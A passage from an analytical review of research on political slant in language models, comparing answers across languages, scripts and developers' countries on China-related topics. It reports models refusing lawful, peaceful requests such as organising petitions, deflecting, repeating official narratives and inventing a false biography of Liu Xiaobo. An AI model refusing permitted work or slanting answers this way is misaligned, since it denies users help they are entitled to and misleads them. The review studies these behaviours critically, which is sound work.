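Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the gap tended to be wider than in the older models. Across 38 countries, the tilt towards the government was stronger where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89, which is very strong for data of this kind. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Like the older models, they completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary web phrases, so the increase probably reflects better memory in general rather than a growing share of state media in their training data.

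This counts against the idea that the gap was a flaw in early chatbots that more careful post-training would fix. But the evidence for newer models comes from automated judges, because the nine research assistants compared only answers from GPT-3.5. The companies have also released more models since May.

### One language in two scripts

Asking a question in Chinese and then in English changes its grammar and vocabulary as well as the training text the model draws on. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) used Chinese throughout and changed only the script, comparing the Simplified characters used in mainland China with the Traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Many characters have different computer codes in the two scripts, so a model can tell the scripts apart even when the sentence is the same.

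When asked in Simplified Chinese characters to describe the Uyghurs, ChatGPT wrote about their language, farming and festivals and ended by mentioning tense relations with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it wrote that the Chinese government was committing genocide and holding Uyghurs in camps.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model ten times to "tell me about" each of 1,147 sensitive subjects, such as censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and each of 491 random nouns as controls. They compared how often the models refused in each script and how opinionated the answers were. They also trained a classifier to recognise censored writing, using articles from Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, and from Chinese Wikipedia. The classifier was right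 91 percent of the time on news articles that were not in its training data. Finally, they measured how closely the answers associated each subject with positive and negative adjectives.

They then repeated everything with the question in English and an instruction to reply in one script or the other. Researchers call English a pivot language in this setup. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference between the scripts.

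| Measure | Chinese question, sensitive subjects | Chinese question, random nouns | English question, sensitive subjects | English question, random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Strength of opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Association with adjectives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Ahmed and colleagues interpret the difference between sensitive subjects and random nouns as a sign of censorship in the training text. With Chinese questions, 17 of the 28 results for sensitive subjects were significant, against 8 of 28 for the nouns. This supports their interpretation, but less strongly than it appears to, because there were more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, and a larger sample makes a difference of the same size more likely to reach significance. Some differences between the scripts evidently have nothing to do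 with politics, since random nouns also produced significant results.

The refusals do not consistently favor either script, although they look like the most consistent evidence. The models refused 9,835 Chinese questions in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified ones, but almost all of the difference came from one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Surprisingly, the classifier marked a substantial share of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored, but almost none of their Simplified ones.

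The tone of the answers is better evidence. On subjects that censors protect from criticism, such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. Differences in grammar cannot explain this gap, and it agrees with what Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English.

Ahmed and colleagues report that asking in English reduced the bias in most models, most clearly by the classifier's measure. But 15 of 28 results for sensitive subjects were still significant, and for strength of opinion the number of models with significant results rose from four to six. The script of the reply evidently matters as well as the language of the question. When a model replies in Simplified characters, the usual phrases in that script can affect the content even if the question was in English.

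### Why the researchers blame the training text

Each of the six studies' results has other possible explanations. The 37-country result, for example, is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues therefore rely on all six studies together, and argue that state control of the training text best explains the results as a whole.

One of *Nature*'s referees thought the conclusion was almost too obvious to need demonstrating, because models are known to reproduce the biases in their training text. The researchers replied that the result was not certain in advance. A model uses many of the same weights for every language, and other teams had found that post-training against toxic language in one language carries over to others. The companies also post-train their models towards values that, the researchers suspect, do not generally favour authoritarian governments. Post-training could therefore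 have removed a slant that came from Chinese text, but the slant remained.

The most natural alternative explanation is ordinary cultural difference. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without state propaganda. Ahmed and colleagues concede that their design cannot rule out cultural differences between mainland China and Taiwan or Hong Kong. But national pride alone does not seem enough to explain the results, because in the freest countries, such as Norway and Finland, answers about the country were no warmer in the local language than in English. People under repressive governments may still praise those governments more, whether from conviction or caution. It is hard to tell which, because censors delete the writing of those who disagree.

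This dispute matters less to an auditor looking for an imposed stance than to a political scientist, because whichever side is right, the model learned the warmth from its training data.

Adaptation to the presumed user is harder to classify. A model may infer from a question in Chinese that the reader lives in China, and write what such a reader would like to hear. Human raters often reward agreeable answers, so post-training could teach this habit, and a developer could even encourage it as cultural sensitivity. But flattery alone does not explain the differences between countries, because readers in free countries presumably like praise too. The model would also need to have learned that a Turkmen reader expects respect for the government and a Norwegian reader expects criticism, and it would most likely have learned this from Turkmen and Norwegian text. Nor does a tendency to please readers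 in China readily explain why the Chinese answers about North Korea are warmer.

A smaller study in the paper's supplement gives some idea of how well models adapt to a reader's country. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. Adaptation would be useful here, since a parent asking in Croatian probably needs the Croatian schedule. The most common answer in all languages was the American schedule. When a country's official timing differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local answer in an estimated 8 percent of cases if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17 percent if 98 percent did.

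The researchers take the rise as a sign that a country's institutions have more influence over a model when few other countries publish in the language. The rise is equally consistent with models adapting their answers to the reader, because such a language reveals more about where the reader lives. The low rates are stronger evidence, since models that so rarely gave parents their own country's schedule were probably not very good at tailoring answers to readers. However, a model can still describe a country favorably to please readers there without knowing its vaccine schedule.

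The paper does less to rule out the possibility that the English stance is the imposed one. If a company had trained its model in English to be frank about repressive governments, and the training had carried over poorly to other languages, the model would criticise Turkmenistan more in English than in Turkmen. Its answers about Norway, where there is less to criticise, would hardly differ. This would produce much the same correlation with press freedom. The comparison with Spanish does not rule this out, because the training could have carried over to Spanish but not to Turkmen.

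The models were also somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of the less free countries than in English, which fits both accounts. Those countries' newspapers may cover China favourably, or the models may have learned to be frank about China in English but not in those languages. Researchers could separate the two accounts by asking about Turkmenistan in a language distant from English but spoken where the press is freer, such as Finnish or Japanese. If Turkmen newspapers cause the gap, the Finnish answers should resemble the English ones. If the cause is English training that didn't carry over to other languages, at least some of the Finnish answers should be as mild as the Turkmen ones.

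### How a gap can close while its cause remains

Waight and colleagues call the gap between languages "just a visible symptom". A company could close the gap and still leave the influence of state media in place, either by heavy fine-tuning or by invisibly translating questions into English and the answers back into the user's language.

An audit that compares a model's answers across languages misses any slant the languages share. Suppose state media make a model's answers about a government 0.5 points more favourable in Chinese and 0.1 points more favourable in English, because some of the effect spills over, as it did in the training experiment. The audit finds a gap of 0.4, which understates the effect on Chinese readers. If the company then routes every question through English, the gap falls to zero and Chinese readers get less slanted answers, but answers in every language are still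 0.1 points more favourable than they would be without state media.

Fine-tuning for agreement could make things worse, because training that rewards only consistency does not determine which language's answer the model will end up giving. The English answers could move towards the Chinese ones, and that model would get the same score in an audit across languages as one that had moved the other way. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need an earlier version of the model or an outside standard, such as what historians have established about an event.

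An auditor could detect hidden translation in a model with published weights by running the model without it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked a model questions in English and it replied in Chinese, differences between the scripts remained. This suggests that a company would have to translate the replies as well as the questions to remove these differences from a closed product.

Web search can bring the slant back, whatever the model's weights contain. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave models articles to read before they answered questions about disputed territories. When the articles came from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and they moved most when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. A service that translated every question into English and then searched the English web could therefore replace propaganda aimed at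 a government's own citizens with propaganda aimed at foreigners.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, which is for developers to clean the training text. A developer could start by excluding the websites of controlled outlets. In Chinese, this would miss most of the affected documents, since only 12 percent of those that matched state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. The developer would need to search for the wording itself, as Waight and colleagues did. Their search was possible only because they already had a large collection of scripted articles, and few such collections are available for other governments.

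Removing official text would be a greater loss in small languages. Controlled outlets supply 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text in the dataset, so a model trained without them would have noticeably less text to learn the language from. Removing official text also would not restore what censors deleted. The developer would have to find critical writing elsewhere, such as by exiles or in translation, and would then be choosing the balance of views itself.

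## Models from different countries asked the same questions

Waight and colleagues audited chatbots from American companies, which, unlike Chinese companies, have no legal duty to protect Beijing's image. Auditors can therefore learn more by asking models from both countries the same questions in English and Chinese, and measuring how the answers differ by country of origin and by language.

Roughly, Chinese web text should make models from both countries answer differently in Chinese than in English, while a Chinese mandate should make Chinese models answer differently from American ones. Auditors can also check whether prompting in Chinese shifts Chinese models more than American ones. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English and in Simplified and Traditional Chinese. With only one model per country,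 however, this comparison can't separate the effect of national origin from other differences between the two products.

### Refusals to questions about Chinese politics

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question began "Please tell me about" and then named a person, event, law or organisation, such as the Great Firewall or the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo.

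The researchers tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025). They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not always get that many from Ernie Bot. They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

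In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. If origin made no difference, the chance of the four Chinese models having the four highest refusal rates would be 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because three of the American models came from OpenAI and the other two were versions of Meta's Llama 2. The chance is 1 in 15 if companies are counted instead of models.

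Pan and Xu's other two measures, answer length and accuracy, separate the Chinese and American models less clearly. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models still wrote shorter answers on average, but GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference. Its answers averaged almost 1,000 characters, according to Pan and Xu's supplement, while ChatGLM's averaged 447, which was longer than those of GPT-4 or either Llama model. BaiChuan and ChatGLM got about 8 percent of answers completely wrong, within the American range of 6 to 10 percent, but DeepSeek got about 22 percent wrong.

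One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The developer may have trained the model to conceal who he was, or the model may have invented a biography because censors had left little text about him.

### From refusals to a mandate

Pan and Xu conclude that Chinese companies probably restrict their models on purpose to comply with the law, but each of their three reasons is weaker than it first appears.

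The first is that the language gaps were much smaller than the origin gap. (They could check this for only three of the Chinese models, because they tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.) But the language gap measures only the part of a data prior that fades when the language changes. If Chinese companies train on more Chinese text than American companies do, the part that carries over to English would widen the origin gap instead.

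Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, Taiwan, the Great Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so poor technology or different customers cannot explain most of their refusals. Differences in training text could still explain the refusals. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them, so the Chinese web has plenty of text on these subjects and much less on the dissidents and protests in the other 115 questions. Their program also counted "I do not know" as a refusal, so a model with no training text about a protest could look the same in the results as one whose developer had restricted its answers.

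The third reason concerns ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least. The version Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and the Chinese models that refused more came out later. This is what we would expect if the Measures caused the refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu say it may be more open because it came from a university laboratory.

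Pan and Xu call their study observational and say that it does not establish a causal link between regulation and the models' behaviour. Their terminology is less cautious, because they reserve "censorship" for legally compelled restrictions but measure it by counting refusals, short answers and errors. By calling these censorship, they assume the cause. Pan owns shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu owns shares in Microsoft. They say that these holdings did not influence the work.

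Comparing models from the same company gives better evidence of deliberate training. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 model gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 and released about a month later, did so for 30 percent. A later version of R1 gave more template replies that read like statements by Party representatives. The country, the language and most of the training text stayed the same, so the change probably came from DeepSeek's later training. The Measures already applied to V3, so they cannot by themselves explain why R1 gave fewer complete answers.

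The refusals Pan and Xu found are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers did something in post-training that American developers did not, but weaker evidence that the law was the reason. A company might also avoid politics to please investors, or because its staff have worked under censorship for so many years that they avoid it without being told to.

### The US government's scores

Counting refusals does not detect a model that answers but repeats the official line. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives.

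In December 2025 CAISI published results of tests in four languages on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The score is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

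The Spanish and Arabic scores help test whether the English stance is the imposed one. If Moonshot had trained the model in English to be more critical of Beijing and that training had not carried over to other languages, the Spanish and Arabic answers should resemble the Chinese ones. They were even further from Beijing's position than the English answers, so the slant seems specific to Chinese. The scores do not show whether it came from Chinese text or from training that Moonshot did mainly in Chinese.

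CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence". When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes the American products that DeepSeek was compared with. This does not make the numbers wrong, but the score counts only Beijing's talking points, so a model that repeated Washington's would not be penalized. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo that says the State and Commerce Departments both test how closely Chinese models follow Beijing's line by asking them standard questions in Chinese and English.

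CAISI's evaluations of three newer Chinese models don't include a narrative score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered security and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, covered only hacking. The narrative scores therefore describe models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

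### Official language in answers about other countries

Training a model to give approved answers about China may also affect its answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, tested this with 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, about Taiwan. The questions ranged from national cuisine to press freedom. CEIAS put them to four Chinese models in April 2026, first in English and then in Chinese. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

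Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 2 if content about China had displaced much of the content about the other country, and 3 if it barely mentioned that country and resembled official rhetoric. In English, 551 of 5,760 answers (9.6 percent) scored 2 or 3. The table gives this share for the ten topics where the problem was worst.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
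| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Chinese articles about Kenya's policy on Taiwan, for example, may consist largely of diplomatic statements, and a model trained on them might repeat those statements without any further training. The English results are harder to explain this way, because people writing in English seldom use Beijing's slogans to answer questions about Australian foreign policy. CEIAS suspects that the cause is the approval process for Chinese models, which requires a company to show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90 percent of 2,000 test questions. A company could pass by training its model to react to words such as "opposition" or "sovereignty" wherever they occur. That would explain why the topic mattered much more than whether the country was friendly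 to China.

Qwen's answers show how targeted this training can be. It rarely mentioned China on most topics, but when CEIAS asked in English about other countries' policies on Taiwan, 86 percent of its answers scored 2 or 3. If this question was among the ten worst, it alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14 percent. Qwen did worst of all the models on questions about Taiwan itself, including one about food, with 97.5 percent. A general surplus of Chinese text would be unlikely to affect one subject so much more than others.

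CEIAS tested no American models, so it measured a language gap but no origin gap. An American model might also insert some official phrases when answering in Chinese. CEIAS asked each question only once. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Some of these companies may add their own instructions or run altered versions of the models. CEIAS says its results show what a typical OpenRouter user might see, not necessarily how the models themselves behave. A report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service inspired the experiment, and CEIAS endorses that report's concerns. CEIAS also states that the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study refused 30 to 60 percent of questions, but one of them, ChatGLM, refused 10 percent.

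In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models. They read the answers closely instead of scoring them. Their most surprising result was that Alibaba's Qwen3 aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. Differences in the training text for each language are unlikely to explain this, because the English answers were much closer to Beijing's position than English text usually is. Alibaba may have done more of its political training in English, either to reach foreign readers or because English examples are plentiful.

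They also tested Kimi K2 Thinking on two platforms. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it had no internet access, it gave propaganda-style answers about Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where it could search the web, it gave balanced answers on some of these subjects. On others, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. These refusals look like the work of a filter, and Moonshot had registered a screening algorithm with the Chinese regulator in 2024. Two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one ran the weights and the other used the website.

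The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence campaigns, paid for *Guided Intelligence*. Colville and colleagues take responsibility for its conclusions and say openly that the study is qualitative. But they asked each question only about three times, and they chose subjects on which they expected to find official messaging. They state that none of the ten companies' models was "completely free" of this messaging, but American models might not be either, since Waight and colleagues found official Chinese phrasing in those too. The two cases above are evidence that particular behaviours exist, but they don't show how common those behaviours are.

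### When the language matters more than the country

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that on many issues about China, the language of the request matters more than the developer's country. They grouped about 13,400 news articles by subject and picked 60 political issues, 30 about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They then asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about each issue. Each model received 36,000 requests, covering every combination of the 60 issues, 100 templates, three phrasings and two languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done well on 500 texts labelled by people, classified each text as supportive, critical, neutral or a refusal.

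A simple measure of stance is the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones. The table shows this measure for the China-related issues, averaged separately for the American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3) and the Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3).

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | −25.0 | +1.4 | 26.4 |
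| Chinese models | −16.1 | +25.7 | 41.8 |
| Origin gap | 8.9 | 24.3 | |

In both groups, changing the language changed the models' stance more than changing the developer's country did. The American models' gap of 26 points cannot come from a Chinese legal mandate, and it agrees with what Waight and colleagues found in ChatGPT and Claude. The Chinese models' gap was 15 points larger, possibly because Chinese text had more influence on them or because their developers added something in Chinese.

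For their own comparison, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the shares of texts in each category under two conditions, and *m* is the average of the two shares, then

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. The result is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ. Over all 60 issues, language had an average effect of 0.0663 and origin 0.0559, so the effect of language was about a fifth larger. It was stronger on many of the China-related issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the handling of COVID-19, while origin was stronger on most of the American ones.

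The measure has no direction, so it also counts changes that favour neither country. According to the paper's abstract, language matters most on sovereignty and human rights, but it clearly outweighed origin mostly on issues of governance, technology and China's image abroad. The Chinese and American models also differed sharply from each other on the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet, subjects on which a Chinese developer would have the strongest reason to intervene. Lim and Röttger say that their claims about origin are descriptive, because they could not separate origin from the training data.

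This seems to contradict Pan and Xu, who found that origin mattered far more than language. The main difference is what the studies counted. Pan and Xu counted refusals and asked mostly about people and events that censors want to keep from readers. Lim and Röttger mostly compared slant, and no model in their study refused more than 5.3 percent of requests in either language. Since web text rarely contains refusals, it would make sense for refusals to follow the developer's country and for slant to follow the language more closely. This explanation is reasonable but tentative, because one study tested only nine models and the other four.

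The developer's country matters even less on questions that Chinese regulators have less reason to care about. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested five American models, two Chinese ones and one from the French company Mistral. In one test, the models rated their agreement with 30 statements from the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. All eight agreed more in Chinese than in English. The difference was statistically significant for four models, none of them from China.

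Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models 39 questions about each of the leaders of 197 states and converted the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). Switching to Chinese raised the score for authoritarian leaders in every model. It rose by 0.13 in DeepSeek and 0.17 in Qwen, less than in Google's Gemini (0.20) or Mistral's model (0.48). Part of this rise applied to leaders in general, because six of the eight models also became more favourable to democratic leaders. Gemini's score for democratic leaders rose slightly more than its score for authoritarian ones. In six models, however, the preference for democratic leaders shrank.

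In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six leaders in March 2025. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, especially in Simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. The French model, Mistral, did not favour Macron more than the others did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Elon Musk, who runs its developer, was publicly criticising him at the time.

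DeepSeek therefore favoured Xi only relative to other models. Chang and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from Western text in the training data and rules the developer added. They quote DeepSeek's written reasoning, which describes a question about Xi as "a highly sensitive topic" and includes a note that the answer should avoid his domestic policies. This is more direct evidence of training on the subject than a rating, but it does not show who wanted the restriction, and a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced its answer.

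Questions about a third country make it easier to separate the effects of Chinese law from those of the language of the text. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site with a stake in the subject, reports an audit of six models on seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's talking points. If Beijing had required support for Moscow, it is unlikely that it would have limited the requirement to Russian. Text from Russia's controlled press is the more likely source, though seven questions is a very small sample.

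### What a country of origin includes

In the broadest comparison, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then had each model judge, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. Both language and region affected the results. They conclude that differences in training text between languages cannot fully explain this, and that developers' design choices must also matter, though they did not try to identify which ones.

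The most striking contrast is between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists. But the two groups differ in both language and country, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Each model also judged its own text, so some of the differences may come from how the models judge rather than what they wrote.

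The differences between models from the same country are more useful. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok leaned towards those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model favoured figures aligned with China and Russia more than Alibaba's did. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for Chinese customers while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete abroad. Both companies operate under the same law, so the law cannot explain the difference. CEIAS likewise found that GLM and Kimi behaved very differently in English despite being subject to the same rules.

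On some subjects, models do not group by country. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 invented international crises. DeepSeek's preference for escalation resembled that of another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2, and of two American models, Google's Gemini and a small Llama.

Besides setting the laws a developer must follow, its country therefore affects which text the company collects, who rates the answers in post-training, which customers it hopes to win and how cautious its managers are. The models also differ in size, and several of the studies above compare Chinese and American models from different years.

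It is not always clear which country a model's views come from either. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A Chinese model may therefore have learned some of its political caution, or some of its liberal views, from ChatGPT. Chinese models also influence models built elsewhere. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and when Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer stated that the model was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". An auditor who classified models by their developers' headquarters would count this as a Japanese model with a pro-Beijing stance.

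A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, does not always reproduce that model's stance. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that other developers had distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

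Auditors could separate the effect of Chinese law from that of Chinese training text by testing models shaped by only one of them. A company in Taiwan or Singapore, for example, might train a model mostly on Chinese text from the mainland without having to satisfy Beijing's regulator. If that model refused to answer as often as DeepSeek's, the text would be the likelier cause of the refusals. If it answered freely but praised Chinese policy as much as DeepSeek's does, that would suggest that DeepSeek's refusals come from the law and its praise from the text.

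## Changing the wording, the persona or the country named

An auditor can learn something about what triggers a stance without building a new model, by keeping one model fixed and changing a single feature of the request. If DeepSeek reliably answers a request about a petition in Shanghai differently from the same request about Atlanta, the changed words caused the difference, because the weights, post-training and general level of caution are the same both times.

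Changing only the country named in a request can show that mentioning China causes a model to answer differently, but not whether the developer intended this. The special treatment might come from a mandate, from the training text or from cautious behavior that nobody planned.

### The same request in three places

The most careful experiment of this kind is by Liu and colleagues, who wrote 216 political requests in English, each from an "ordinary citizen". The requests covered 18 policy topics, such as pensions, voter identification and campus speech, and varied independently in three ways. The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy. The citizen wanted help either organising other people, for example in a petition, boycott or strike, or doing a solitary task such as writing an opinion piece. The request was about two cities in China, two in a foreign democracy, or two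 invented towns such as Riverton and Oakvale, and only the names of the cities and the government changed between these versions. Everything the citizens proposed was lawful and peaceful.

The four Chinese models refused 28.5 percent of the requests set in the invented towns, close to the 24.0 percent already reported for foreign democracies and far below the 86.1 percent for China. This shows that the models treat China as the exception. If they had been giving Western democracies special leniency, they should have refused requests about the invented towns roughly as often as requests about China.

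When a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city, Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical framework. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. All four models showed this gap, though they differ a good deal in other ways.

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Extra refusals when the request involves organising others |
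|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

The foreign countries chosen were all democracies, which is a weakness. China differs from them both because the developers are based there and because organising a petition there can get someone arrested. A model that was less likely to help people organise under any authoritarian government would produce the same numbers, even if it didn't treat China's government differently from the others.

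### Organising people and criticising the government

King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that censors of Chinese social media left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models make the same distinction. Across all settings, the Chinese models refused 32.6 percent of the solitary tasks and 59.7 percent of the requests to organise others. Opposing the government also raised refusals, but by 15 percentage points rather than 27.

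For requests that support the government, refusals rose from 23.6 percent for solitary tasks to 53.7 percent for organising. A developer who only wanted to shield the government from criticism would have no reason to obstruct a rally in its favour, but a censor worried about crowds would.

I put less weight on this result than on the one about China. The table shows that DeepSeek did not refuse organising more often than solitary work, though it refused nearly everything about China, which left little room for an increase. The apolitical control is also small. Liu and colleagues included requests about activities such as a charity book drive, to check whether the models refuse organising more often even when it isn't political. The reported effect of 8 points amounts to three refusals in 24 for organising and one in 24 for working alone. The effect on political requests was 18.8 points larger,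 but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.26) when the test allows for there being only four models.

The four American models showed the same pattern, refusing 15.0 percent of requests to organise and 0.5 percent of solitary tasks. Two small models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, together refused 48.6 percent of requests to organise and 5.6 percent of solitary tasks, a wider gap than in the large Chinese models.

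The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of the solitary tasks that criticised the government, which the censors in the earlier research would often have tolerated. In a separate test in Chinese, Liu and colleagues asked the models only to label the requests. Three of the four correctly labelled solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation 95.2 percent of the time, so the refusals were not caused by a failure to distinguish criticism from mobilisation. The fourth, Doubao, declined to label 62 of its 432 political items, and 61 of those were about organising people in China. One plausible reason for the extra refusals is that a company risks more by letting a forbidden answer through than by refusing a harmless request.

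### A recognisable boundary with an unknown cause

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organising stayed about the same, at roughly 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to 18.4. Part of this drop occurred because the models more often deflected in Chinese instead of refusing. When the researchers counted deflections as unhelpful too, the gap rose to 32.3 points, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed more than two fifths of it.

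Even 32 points is about half the English figure. A mandate applied only in Chinese should have produced the strongest effect in Chinese. The gap alone does not show whether the models became more helpful about China, which would mean the restriction is weaker in Chinese, or less helpful about everywhere else, which would mean it has spread to other countries.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models preserve a recognisable political boundary. They predicted from research on censorship that refusals would depend on whether the request concerned China and on whether it involved collective action. Both predictions held when the rest of the request stayed the same. General caution alone would not explain why the models treated Shanghai and Riverton differently.

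Liu and colleagues do not conclude that Chinese regulation caused the boundary, because developers' countries differ in more than their laws. Their results cannot distinguish between three explanations they list for the breadth of the refusals: companies being cautious under unclear rules, safety training on related harms that carried over to politics, and the training text. They also counted blocks by a provider's own content filter as refusals, so some of the behaviour may come from the filter rather than the model's weights.

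This restraint seems right to me, mainly because the American models, which no Chinese regulator supervises, also treated China as the exception.

### Protest flyers for ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) helps show whether models treat China differently from other authoritarian countries. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from an Australian address, so the restrictive countries' speech laws did not apply to the user. The Board also switched off the cloud services'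 optional filters.

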